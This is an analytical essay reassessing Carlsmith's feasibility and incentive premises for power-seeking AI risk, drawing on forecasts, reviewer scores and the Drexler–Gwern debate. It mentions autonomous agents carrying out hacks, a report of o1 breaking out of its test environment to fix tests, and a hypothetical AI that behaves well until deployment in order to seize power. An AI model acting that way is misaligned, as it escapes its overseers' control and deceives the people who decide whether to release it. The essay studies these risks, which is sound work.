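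This forecast is closer to Carlsmith's premise than the survey is. If a company prefers an AI to the world's best researchers, that AI outperforms the best humans at a task that brings a lot of power, and has more or less automated it. If the AI also makes plans and understands how power is useful, it is an APS system.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds quickly. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks studying how the AI company Anthropic develops its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase in speed. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI had sped up progress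 by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line put the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work put it in mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on a few recent measurements from one company and assume that trends there will continue.

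METR has doubts about those measurements and thinks the true increase in speed could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the public version, saying it was confidential and could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

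Another reader of the same report, the newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He says these dates will be later if laboratories or governments agree to limit the pace.

Lifland and his co-authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system. If people took this advice and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast wouldn't have been wrong, because it assumes no slowdown. That assumption is sensible for a forecast meant as a warning, but readers can't use the 2027 date to predict what will actually happen without first estimating how likely a slowdown is.

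The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts on a narrower question. In April and May 2026, the institute's panel predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, and 2037 among members of the public. When the survey began, the best model reached that success rate only on tasks that take an expert about an hour and a half.

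This is a forecast about what developers will build, since a model's success can't be measured until the model exists. An eight-hour programming task is also far below Carlsmith's standard, since good programmers finish such tasks every working day. The panel's dates are mainly useful for checking the 2027 forecast. It is hard to see how a company could do without its human researchers while its AI still often failed at a day's programming. The median expert in the spring would therefore have thought 2027 too early, but the panel answered months before METR's report.

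There are also reasons to expect slower progress. Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* summarises the 2026 edition of Stanford's five-yearly report on the state of AI, whose panel believes that training ever larger systems on ever more data is running into limits on both data and computing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, though the sample is too small to show what the field believes. By contrast, METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

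These disagreements are about a few years or decades, and Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 is more than 40 years away. Someone who trusts the 2042 survey date and someone who trusts the 2027 forecast can both think it very likely that APS systems will be feasible by then. Only the date for automating every occupation falls after 2070, and an APS system doesn't need to do every job.

### Whether APS systems already exist

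If an APS system existed now, that would settle the question about 2070. Whether one does depends a good deal on how strictly one reads the definition. Carlsmith requires superiority only on "some set of tasks" and doesn't say how large the set must be. On a loose reading, a system that could only hack would qualify if it hacked better than anyone alive and also had the other two properties. But he adds that the system should be able to almost fully automate those tasks, which even a very good assistant can't do.

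Agentic planning is now the easiest of the three properties to find. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents that autonomous AI agents carried out in 2026. Breaking into a computer system usually takes a series of steps in which each depends on the result of the last, so it is a fairly clear case of making and carrying out a plan. Hacking is also on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks, but these incidents don't establish that the agents were better than the best human hackers.

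Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Today's chatbots can fluently discuss what would happen if they gained computing power or resisted being switched off. But Carlsmith also requires a system to use that understanding when it makes plans, and fluent discussion doesn't show that it does. He made a similar point about GPT-3, a 2020 language model, writing that its outputs need not reveal whether it was planning.

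The evidence from science and mathematics on how AI compares with the best humans is mixed. AI has gone further than most researchers expected. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought AI would take about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and about 19 years to research and write a high-quality paper on machine learning. Three years later, according to Smith, the AI100 panel counts mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

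These are signs of rapid progress, but they fall short of Carlsmith's standard. A workshop usually accepts weaker papers than the main conference does, and one accepted paper shows that a system can succeed but not how often it fails. A field can also be transformed without being automated. Calculators and computers changed mathematics while people still did most of the creative work.

The best evidence about open-ended research comes from AI development itself, because METR observed it from the inside. AI now does much of that work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's own figures that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and that by August it completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The best systems can now do research tasks that take experts hours or days,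 up from a few seconds in 2023.

Yet Anthropic employees told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through AI working entirely alone. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

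The gap between 12 and 2 is roughly what we would expect if AI were excellent at the well-defined parts of research and much weaker at the rest. When AI does the coding in a tenth of the time, researchers still have to decide which experiments are worth running and what an unexpected result means, and those decisions start to limit how fast the work goes. Waiting for computing power could have the same effect, so the gap doesn't prove that AI lacks judgement. Either way, nobody has yet reported a system that can almost fully automate AI research.

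So on a strict reading, which requires a system to take over a whole field such as scientific research, APS systems probably didn't exist in late 2026. On a loose reading, which requires only hacking, they may already have existed, and the main doubt is how the best agents compare with the best people. Experts disagree on similar questions. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists, and only 3.9% said nobody can ever build it.

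Carlsmith's 65% was reasonable in 2021, but it now looks too low, and a figure of about 95% is defensible. For the premise to fail, developers would have to stay stuck on getting AI to do open-ended work for more than four decades, or people would have to stop the research soon and keep it stopped. Affordability is less of an obstacle than it was. The AI100 panel calls current investment in AI infrastructure unprecedented, though companies can spend that much only while investors are willing to fund it.

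Replacing 65% with 95% and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers raises his total from 5.1% to about 7.5%. The later probabilities should probably rise too, because if APS systems become feasible in 2030 rather than 2069, people have 40 years instead of one to deploy them and lose control of them before the deadline. But Carlsmith warns that his low standard includes systems that may not be very threatening, even collectively. Even if today's hacking agents count as APS systems, which would settle the first premise, it doesn't follow that agents of that kind could permanently disempower humanity.

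## Carlsmith's second premise: strong incentives to build and deploy it

Carlsmith assumes half of his incentives premise, that "there are strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities, in general." He argues for the other half, that people who automate this sort of work will have good reason to use systems that make plans and understand power, even if simpler tools are available.

The incentive to build highly capable AI is hard to dispute. Anyone who could automate scientific research or military planning would gain a great deal, and investors are already spending enormous sums in the hope of doing so. Informed people disagree much more about whether there are strong incentives to build AI that plans and pursues goals. Someone can expect AI to transform the economy and still think that most of it will resemble a very good calculator more than an employee.

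### Flammable tables

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusually wide sense. In his example, people will pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table uses flammable wood. He would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with a fireproof one.

Similarly, people can have an incentive to build APS systems without wanting an agent. They might only want a cure for a disease, and an APS system might be the cheapest way to get it. This makes the premise easier to satisfy.

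A company could also build an APS system without deciding to, if it set out to make a good research assistant and ended up with a system that plans and understands power. Anyone who wanted to prevent APS systems would then have to stop people from making good research assistants, or persuade them to accept worse ones.

The example leaves it unclear whether a "strong incentive" is what remains after subtracting the drawbacks, and Carlsmith doesn't say. If flammable tables keep burning houses down, insurers and governments will make them expensive to sell, and the incentive to make them will shrink. Subtracting the drawbacks makes the premise harder to satisfy, but building then follows almost automatically. Otherwise the premise is easy to satisfy, and people might still have better reasons not to build. Carlsmith mentions that the dangers of APS systems could push developers towards other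 kinds of AI, but he leaves those dangers out when he explains his 80%, which suggests he was mostly thinking about the benefits.

### Three reasons to expect agents

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. Many tasks people want done, such as selling a product, running an experiment or winning an election, involve choosing actions by predicting their results. Planning is especially valuable in new, complicated situations that leave little room for trial and error. Strategic awareness helps because a system that works among people has to understand what they want and which ways of achieving its objective are available. In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith gave the examples of running companies, helping to design policy and acting as a personal assistant.

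Carlsmith thinks planning could be useful even to a system that only answers questions. To make a good forecast, it might have to decide which data to collect and which lines of reasoning to pursue. So keeping AI away from robots and bank accounts wouldn't remove the demand for planning.

His next reason is that the techniques available to developers may favor building such systems. Some valuable jobs, like designing a railway system or being a chief executive, provide very little data to learn from. The most efficient way to automate them may be to train a general agent with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to each job. Strategic awareness may also be hard to leave out, because developers train AI on huge amounts of internet text, which can teach a system about its own situation. This point was good in 2021 and looks stronger now that ordinary chatbots can discuss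 what would happen if someone tried to switch them off.

Finally, agency might appear as a byproduct. If planning helps a system predict text, training it hard enough to predict text might produce planning, whether or not its designers want or notice it. A system might also work out strategically important facts from data that looked harmless, or several simple systems might interact in ways that amount to agency. Carlsmith called this idea "more speculative" in his talk.

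Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. There is now a little evidence for this view. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But this is a single case, and o1 was still pursuing the task that people had given it.

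These three reasons are not fully independent. Carlsmith notes that planning is more likely to appear as a byproduct of training if it is useful. If planning were useless for most work, training would rarely produce it and developers would rarely need general agents. He writes that learning this would be "a substantial source of comfort".

### How people might do without them

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that these incentives will be weak. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic awareness, and perhaps most valuable work won't either. Specialised tools are also often better than general ones, as a proper torch is better than the one on a phone. Developers might also avoid APS systems because they are dangerous, or because it might be possible to wrong a system with such a mind.

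Carlsmith is wary of arguing that because people use some ability to do a task, AI will need it too, and he thinks such arguments have a poor record. In 2021 it was unclear whether the best program for the strategy game StarCraft used high-level planning, though one might have expected it to need this to play well. Self-driving cars at the time managed with a narrow picture of the world rather than the broad understanding of their surroundings that driving might have seemed to require.

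But general systems have advantages too. A manufacturer that redesigns its product doesn't want to replace all its robots, and most people would rather have one assistant than separate ones for email, travel and scheduling. Coordinating many specialised systems also takes work.

A group of simple systems can also add up to an APS system. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning:

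- one system generates plans;
- another predicts how much each plan would earn;
- another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical;
- another breaks the chosen plan into tasks and hands them to further systems.

None of these systems has the company's long-term earnings as its own objective, but together they make plans to pursue those earnings using a good model of the world. The whole arrangement therefore has agentic planning and strategic awareness, so a preference for small, specialised systems doesn't make the incentives premise false. The premise would be false if people had no strong reason to connect the systems this way, or if they kept enough of the important steps for themselves.

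Carlsmith likes the idea of people doing some of the steps, because this provides a check on the steps the AI does. But he expects pressure to remove the people as the AI gets faster and they slow it down.

### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

Two writers have argued about this at much greater length. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model called comprehensive AI services. Researchers already build AI by combining components. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs separate parts for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people mean. Drexler expects this to continue until AI services can do any task at a superhuman level. One of those services would be developing new services, so the whole collection could be arbitrarily general without containing any general agent.

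Drexler does expect people to build agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk published by EA Global, an effective altruism conference series, he said that agents "are not central, they are products". He denies that anyone would gain much by packing every ability into one self-improving agent with broad goals of its own. Doing so would make the agent harder to align and remove the safety of having independent systems check each other. He also thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions to AI.

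In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues nearly the opposite. A "tool AI" only provides information, and people decide what to do with it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea, gave the example of Google Maps, which shows drivers a route they are free to ignore. Gwern thinks such tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

One incentive is economic. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make each decision, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, a company gains more by removing the person.

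People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

His other reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that had never come up in human games. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only give advice.

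The economic argument is the better of the two. Many of Gwern's examples of "actions" are choices such as which part of a picture an image classifier examines, or how large a correction a training program makes. These choices can improve performance, but they have little to do with planning in the outside world and nothing to do with understanding power. The proof also leaves out price and danger, which can lead people to choose a less capable product, as when they buy a bicycle instead of a van.

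Drexler and Gwern are partly discussing different kinds of AI. As Carlsmith notes, Drexler mainly objects to self-improving agents with very broad goals, and an APS system needn't be one. For example, a company might rent out an AI for a week to test a client's computer security. Drexler would consider this a service with a bounded task. But if the AI also makes plans, understands what gaining power would let it do, and hacks better than the best people, it is an APS system. So people could have strong incentives to build APS systems even if Drexler is right that huge all-purpose agents are a bad investment.

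Drexler and Gwern disagree surprisingly little about whether AGI agents will be built. Drexler thinks that AI services would weaken the practical incentives to create them, but would also make them easier to create. Because so many people dream of AGI, he writes, "it seems likely that AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". Gwern is confident that the incentives are strong, but allows that regulation and fear of disaster "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he adds that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Both therefore treat the strength of the incentives and whether the agents will be built as separate questions.

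### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent events support Gwern's view of demand. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because their users want it. Anthropic has published the best figures, which cover its own work. By August 2026, AI had completed 26% of the company's research and development under light supervision. This is a fair, if rough, measure of how much work the company now gives to agents, because a system that finishes a piece of research under light supervision has to choose its own intermediate steps.

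If AI did about a quarter of the work with only high-level supervision, people were more closely involved in most of the rest, which fits what Anthropic's employees told METR. This gives some support to Drexler, who expected AI research to be automated piece by piece within the ordinary process of development, and that is roughly what has happened.

It is less clear that people will stay involved. Anthropic's employees felt far more productive than the pace of its models suggested. If slow human decisions caused even part of that gap, then by Amdahl's law the company has a growing reason to automate those decisions too.

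Large language models also fit poorly with Drexler's picture of many differentiated components, because one model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Four years later, he restated his case with these models in mind in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, and still presented general intelligence as something that flexible systems of services can have. This view can accommodate much of what has happened, since a modern agent is often a language model combined with other software that lets it search, run programs and check its work. But the combination still plans and acts, much as the parts of Carlsmith's automated chief executive do together.

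Anthropic is an unusual user of AI agents because it makes them, its staff know their weaknesses, and programming is easier to check than most work. It also sells agents, so it has a motive to report that it relies on them. Its figures show strong demand for agents in AI research, but they are much weaker evidence of how a hospital or a law firm would use them. Demand in AI research is probably enough for Carlsmith's premise, since he needs strong incentives for only some powerful tasks, and his list of those tasks includes scientific research and engineering.

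### What the 80% measures

Carlsmith gives the incentives premise an 80% chance of being true. The remaining 20% "comes centrally from" the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful. Collections of specialised systems might do the work without amounting to an APS system, or neural networks might do it without planning in the relevant sense. He expects simpler systems to be important in any case, but in the scenarios where the premise is false, he writes, they are "basically the only game in town".

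So the 20% is almost entirely doubt about engineering. It hardly covers the possibility that APS systems would be extremely useful but people would refuse to build them out of fear, because the law forbids it, or because they think it would be wrong. Expecting such a refusal is not a reason to lower the 80%, because the incentives, as Carlsmith defines them, could be just as strong in that world.

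The 20% is a doubt about engineering, so evidence about engineering should change it. In 2021 Carlsmith could reasonably say that existing AI lacked planning ability, strategic awareness, or both, and that this might indicate which systems would matter economically. The evidence now points the other way, because developers are working hard to sell systems that plan. A probability of about 95% seems reasonable today. The remaining doubt is whether planning combined with real strategic awareness will be worth paying for, since an agent can be excellent at fixing software without using any understanding of power.

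Changing both Carlsmith's 80% for incentives and his 65% for feasibility to 95%, while keeping the other four figures the same, raises his total from 5.1% to about 8.9%. The two premises about whether people can and would want to build APS systems then reduce the risk very little. The total depends almost entirely on the other four premises and on whatever they assume about building.

### Where the building step went

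In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith went through the premises quickly. He said that there would be strong incentives to build these systems once people can, then began his next premise, that it would be hard to get their objectives right, with "once we're building these systems". He did not explain at that point why having an incentive would lead people to build them. He gave a very short argument for this later, when he said that the systems' usefulness gives a reason to expect people to try to build them, "and so I think we probably will".

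Carlsmith is clearest near the end of the written report, where he says that humanity may not be ready to create such powerful minds but assumes that "we—or at least, some of us—are going to barrel ahead anyway". The words "some of us" matter because his argument doesn't need humanity as a whole to choose to build APS systems, only enough people who can afford to.

Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise already includes the chance that somebody builds and deploys an APS system, so that chance must be at least 65% if the first three premises are true. The chance of serious damage after deployment would be about 72% if he put the chance of building and deployment at 90%, and about 93% if he put it at 70%. He doesn't say which of these is closer to his view.

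The probability of the building step also depends a good deal on how visible the danger is to developers. By the fourth premise, readers are supposing that safe APS systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If developers know this, they have more reason to hold back than they would in an average world where APS systems are feasible and useful, but if they don't, they may build with a clear conscience.

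### Deciding whether to deploy

Carlsmith says much more about deployment than about building. He imagines a group of people, perhaps at a company or in a government, who have a misaligned APS system and must decide whether to release it. They could also test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think it is that the system is aligned, and on what they expect to gain or lose in each case. If p is their probability that it is aligned, they release it when

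p × (value if aligned) + (1 − p) × (value if misaligned) > value of the best alternative.

Carlsmith treats this kind of calculation as a toy model and doesn't put numbers into it, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing an aligned system and lose $20 billion by releasing a misaligned one. That loss is roughly what he says the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing directly. If waiting to do more testing is worth $7 billion to the company, it should release the system now only if it is more than 90% sure that the system is aligned. If a rival is about to release something similar and waiting is therefore worth only $1 billion, the company needs to be only more than 70% sure.

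The gains Carlsmith lists include profit, power for a company or country, prestige, scientific excitement and help with problems such as disease. A developer may also want to keep up with a competitor, or to stop someone else from deploying first. The losses include fines, a ruined reputation, an unreliable product, and harm to the developers' own families and to everyone else.

A company deciding whether to deploy may give very little weight to harm to everyone else. If a misaligned system in the example would do $1 trillion of damage to other people, a company that is 70% sure its system is safe imposes an expected cost of $300 billion on them for a chance to earn $10 billion. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where most of the harm from emissions falls on people other than the emitters. He also mentions drug companies as a reason for hope. They compete fiercely to be first without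 abandoning safety, perhaps because regulation and legal liability keep standards up.

The number of developers also matters. If each of three developers has an independent 5% chance of recklessly releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%. With 20 developers, it is about 64%. Real developers aren't independent, since they read the same research and face some of the same laws, so the true increase could be smaller. But errors in judgment add to the risk, because the developer most likely to release a system is often the one who has most underestimated the danger. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

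Carlsmith doesn't expect anyone to deliberately release a system that is obviously useless or hostile. He worries more about systems that do very well in testing. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they saw a good opportunity. At first the scientists keep them locked up. As a pandemic spreads or a rival country gets ahead, refusing their help becomes harder. An AI that wanted to gain influence could make this worse by behaving well until its developers released it.

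This account explains well why a sensible person might release a dangerous system, but it starts too late to support the building step because the people in it already have an APS system. Much of the same reasoning could apply to building, since profit and rivalry are reasons to build as well as to release. But a company deciding whether to start building has not yet spent the money, and it has no test results to encourage or deter it.

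Carlsmith's account also omits the downsides of releasing an aligned system, which matter for bans. His summary diagram has a box for them, marked only "Not discussed", next to one for the downsides of releasing a misaligned system. Yet some of the strongest reasons against APS systems would apply even to aligned ones. A government might forbid all of them because it can't tell which are safe, or because voters are angry about losing their jobs. A developer who broke such a law would face penalties however well the system behaved. Elsewhere Carlsmith mentions technologies that people have held back from, such as human cloning, but he doesn't connect them to the decision to release a system.

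### Dropping the premise

In an appendix, Carlsmith tries a version of the argument with three premises, partly to check whether the number of steps was distorting his answer. This version has no premise about incentives and combines the last three premises of the original argument into one.

| Claim | Six-premise version | Three-premise version |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
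| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | left out |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 35% |
| Deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 24.7% (65% × 40% × 95%) | 20% |
| Total | about 5.1% | about 4.6% |

Carlsmith lowers both of the later probabilities, so removing the 80% factor doesn't raise the total by a quarter, as it would if nothing else changed. The later probabilities now also cover worlds without strong incentives, where misaligned systems look less attractive and people are presumably less likely to deploy them. His doubt about incentives is therefore still in the calculation, as part of the other premises.

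He moves slightly too much of it. The short version covers every catastrophe that the long version covers, plus any that happen without strong incentives, such as one caused by scientific curiosity, so its total should be at least as high, but it is lower. To match the long version, the 20% would have to be about 23%. This is a minor slip, since Carlsmith rounds the short version's total to 5% and warns that small differences between his numbers mean little. The comparison is some evidence that the 5% doesn't come from having too many steps, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises when he chose the new figures.

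He also negates each of the six premises to give six ways the world could avoid this kind of catastrophe before 2070. APS systems might not be feasible, or people might lack strong incentives to build them. Alignment might not be so hard, the systems might never seek power on a large scale, their power-seeking might not disempower everyone, or disempowerment might not be a catastrophe. The list has no separate entry for a world in which people could build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and decide against it. Readers who expect that outcome have to count it under the entry for systems that never seek power on a large scale. Carlsmith gives that entry 35%, and it also has to include every world in which people build APS systems and nothing goes badly wrong.

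## How reviewers and superforecasters scored the two premises

Carlsmith's 65% and 80% are his own guesses, and other people have scored the same two premises. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of his report. Twelve of them let him publish their comments, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects these with some of his replies. An academic economist also wrote a review but kept it private. In 2023 a group of superforecasters answered nearly the same questions.

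Open Philanthropy chose the twelve reviewers, who include four academic philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace) as well as people who work full-time on the dangers of AI, such as Nate Soares. They aren't a representative sample of experts, so an average of their numbers would be a poor guide to what experts in general believe. The numbers are more useful for finding where careful readers of the same argument disagree.

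### The questions on the form

Reviewers could comment on anything, but Open Philanthropy also gave them a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Aschenbrenner (2021) filled it in as someone "less steeped in the AI debate". Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, also filled in the form.

For the feasibility premise, reviewers were asked on the form for a rough probability that APS systems will become possible and affordable by 2070. Unlike part of the AI Impacts survey, the form had no instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so the reviewers' figures should allow for wars and early bans.

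According to the form, Carlsmith "assumes" strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general. The form also listed his three reasons for expecting people to want APS systems in particular. Respondents then estimated how likely it is that "there will be strong incentives to build APS systems" if they become feasible. The question left out "deploy", and the next part of the form was about alignment, so respondents were not asked to estimate how likely it was that anyone would build an APS system.

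### The scores

The table gives each reviewer's probabilities for the first two premises and their overall estimate, as Carlsmith reported them. The "Both" and "Other four" columns are products of each reviewer's figures.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Both | Other four | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 20% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 24% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
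| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 69% | 63% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 49% | 23% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 59% | 51% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 33% | 28% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | none | – | – | over 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 44% | 8% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 15% | 0.00015% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 8% | 21% (three premises) | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2% |
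| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% (unclear) | 50% | about 50% | – | under 0.001% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 52% | 9.9% | 5% |

Taken at face value, the eleven people's probabilities for the first two premises multiply to between 8% and about 69%, a factor of nearly nine. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to 65%, a factor of about three million, so most of their disagreement must come from the later premises.

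Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's estimates are at the two extremes. Kokotajlo's product for the first two premises is about 4.6 times Thorstad's, but his product for the other four is more than 400,000 times as large. If Thorstad used Kokotajlo's probabilities for the first two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would still be about 0.0001%. If Kokotajlo used Thorstad's first two, his six probabilities would multiply to about 9%, still higher than Carlsmith's 5%.

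(Kokotajlo's own six numbers multiply to 44%, well below his overall 65%. Reviewers didn't have to calculate their overall estimates from their answers, and he was one of those who raised the multiple-stage objection.)

Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because he gave 0.1% to the premise that alignment is much harder and 0.5% to the premise that misaligned systems disempower humanity. He wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In his 2026 paper, he argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough for the argument from power-seeking.

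The pattern still holds without Thorstad's estimates. The product of Lifland's probabilities for the first two premises is about 2.4 times Garfinkel's, while his product for the other four is about 30 times Garfinkel's.

Wallace, by contrast, is more worried than Carlsmith on the later premises, but his overall estimate is low almost entirely because he gives only a 10% chance that it will be feasible to build APS systems. If he raised that to Carlsmith's 65% and changed nothing else, his total would rise from about 2% to about 11%.

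### Why some reviewers doubted feasibility

Wallace expected advanced AI to take longer than Carlsmith did. He also suspected that understanding an AI's goals and motivations is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system, and he doubted that people would use anything as crude as training data to teach AI its goals. If he is right, APS systems are harder to build, but by the time people can build them, they will also know a good deal about aligning them.

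This view has become less plausible. Developers have used training on enormous amounts of data to make agents that can plan and break into computer systems, but they still understand little of what happens inside these agents. If APS systems are built the same way, Wallace's argument would give much less reason to expect alignment to be easy.

Aschenbrenner put the probability that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at 25%, because he thought they were much harder to build than powerful AI in general. He expected human-level language models first and planning over long periods much later, and he wanted a longer discussion of the AI systems that would exist in between. He was also more optimistic about alignment, because he thought people would gain experience during that period and could use simpler systems to help align the more dangerous ones.

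Garfinkel gave 30% without explanation, though he had doubts about the definition of APS systems. He pointed out that the tasks on Carlsmith's list aren't usually performed by one person. Thousands of people and many pieces of software have contributed to the International Space Station, for example, so an AI system that automated engineering might be a loose network of separate models. He suggested defining APS systems to exclude such networks. This narrower definition would make the feasibility premise harder to satisfy, because engineering could be fully automated without any single system doing it. Carlsmith hesitated because he didn't want readers to think that a world of many connected models had none of the problems he described.

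The highest answer may be the anonymous computer scientist's, which Carlsmith's table records as over 99%, with a note that it might instead mean over 0.99%. That person might have been almost certain that APS systems will be feasible, or might have meant only that the chance is at least about 1%. The highest unambiguous answer is the anonymous software engineer's 90%.

These scores are also old. Aschenbrenner warned that his scores reflected his views as of about July 2021. Lifland gave APS systems a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070, but by late 2026 he and Kokotajlo thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

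If every reviewer's feasibility score were changed to 95% and their other answers stayed the same, Wallace's product would rise from about 2% to 16%, Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2%, and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.3%. Kokotajlo's would rise by less than a quarter. Rapid progress in AI should therefore have brought some of their estimates closer together, but it can't settle most of their disagreement.

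### What they made of "strong incentives"

The median score for incentives is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's, and four of the eleven reviewers who answered gave that number. They had all just read his report, and Aschenbrenner wrote, "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me." A reader with no strong view can easily accept the number in front of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be.

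Aschenbrenner expected the incentives to build APS systems to be large. He thought that an AI that only answers questions would probably still need people to work with it, so the number of available people would limit how much it could produce. If APS systems could replace those people, companies could expand by adding more machines. He found it quite plausible that explosive economic growth would require APS systems, in which case there would be an enormous amount of money in building them.

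Garfinkel agreed that incentives would be strong but rejected Carlsmith's main reason, that planning is especially useful. He argued that a system can, in principle, learn from experience to do anything it could do by planning. Given enough games, a version of AlphaGo that didn't plan could match the one that did. But giving a system that much real-world experience is often impractical, so letting it predict the results of its actions is far more efficient. He therefore put most weight on Carlsmith's second reason, that APS systems may be the most efficient systems to build with the available techniques.

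Carlsmith replied with the example of a system that lands on a new planet and has a limited time to build a working car out of unfamiliar materials. He found it hard to see how the system could do this without modelling its surroundings and predicting the effects of its actions. He thought Garfinkel was mainly interested in planning as a way to improve a system's general behaviour, whereas he himself meant the planning that a finished system does when it decides what to do next.

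The difference matters less than it seems for building APS systems. Suppose a company could get a good logistics system either by letting the system plan or by giving it 1,000 years of practice. The company would have a strong incentive to choose planning, even if both finished systems were equally good. Garfinkel's argument would imply a weak incentive only if practice became very easy to provide.

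He was less convinced that planning would appear as a byproduct of training. He thought the best evidence for this would be models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 now do that, but OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Its success is therefore better evidence that developers want this ability than that it appears as a byproduct.

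Thorstad gave the incentives premise its lowest score, 20%. In his review, he asked for more clarity about what agentic planning is and how much strategic awareness a system needs. This may explain his score, since a reader who thinks the definition requires a system to understand power over people in general will see less reason to build one.

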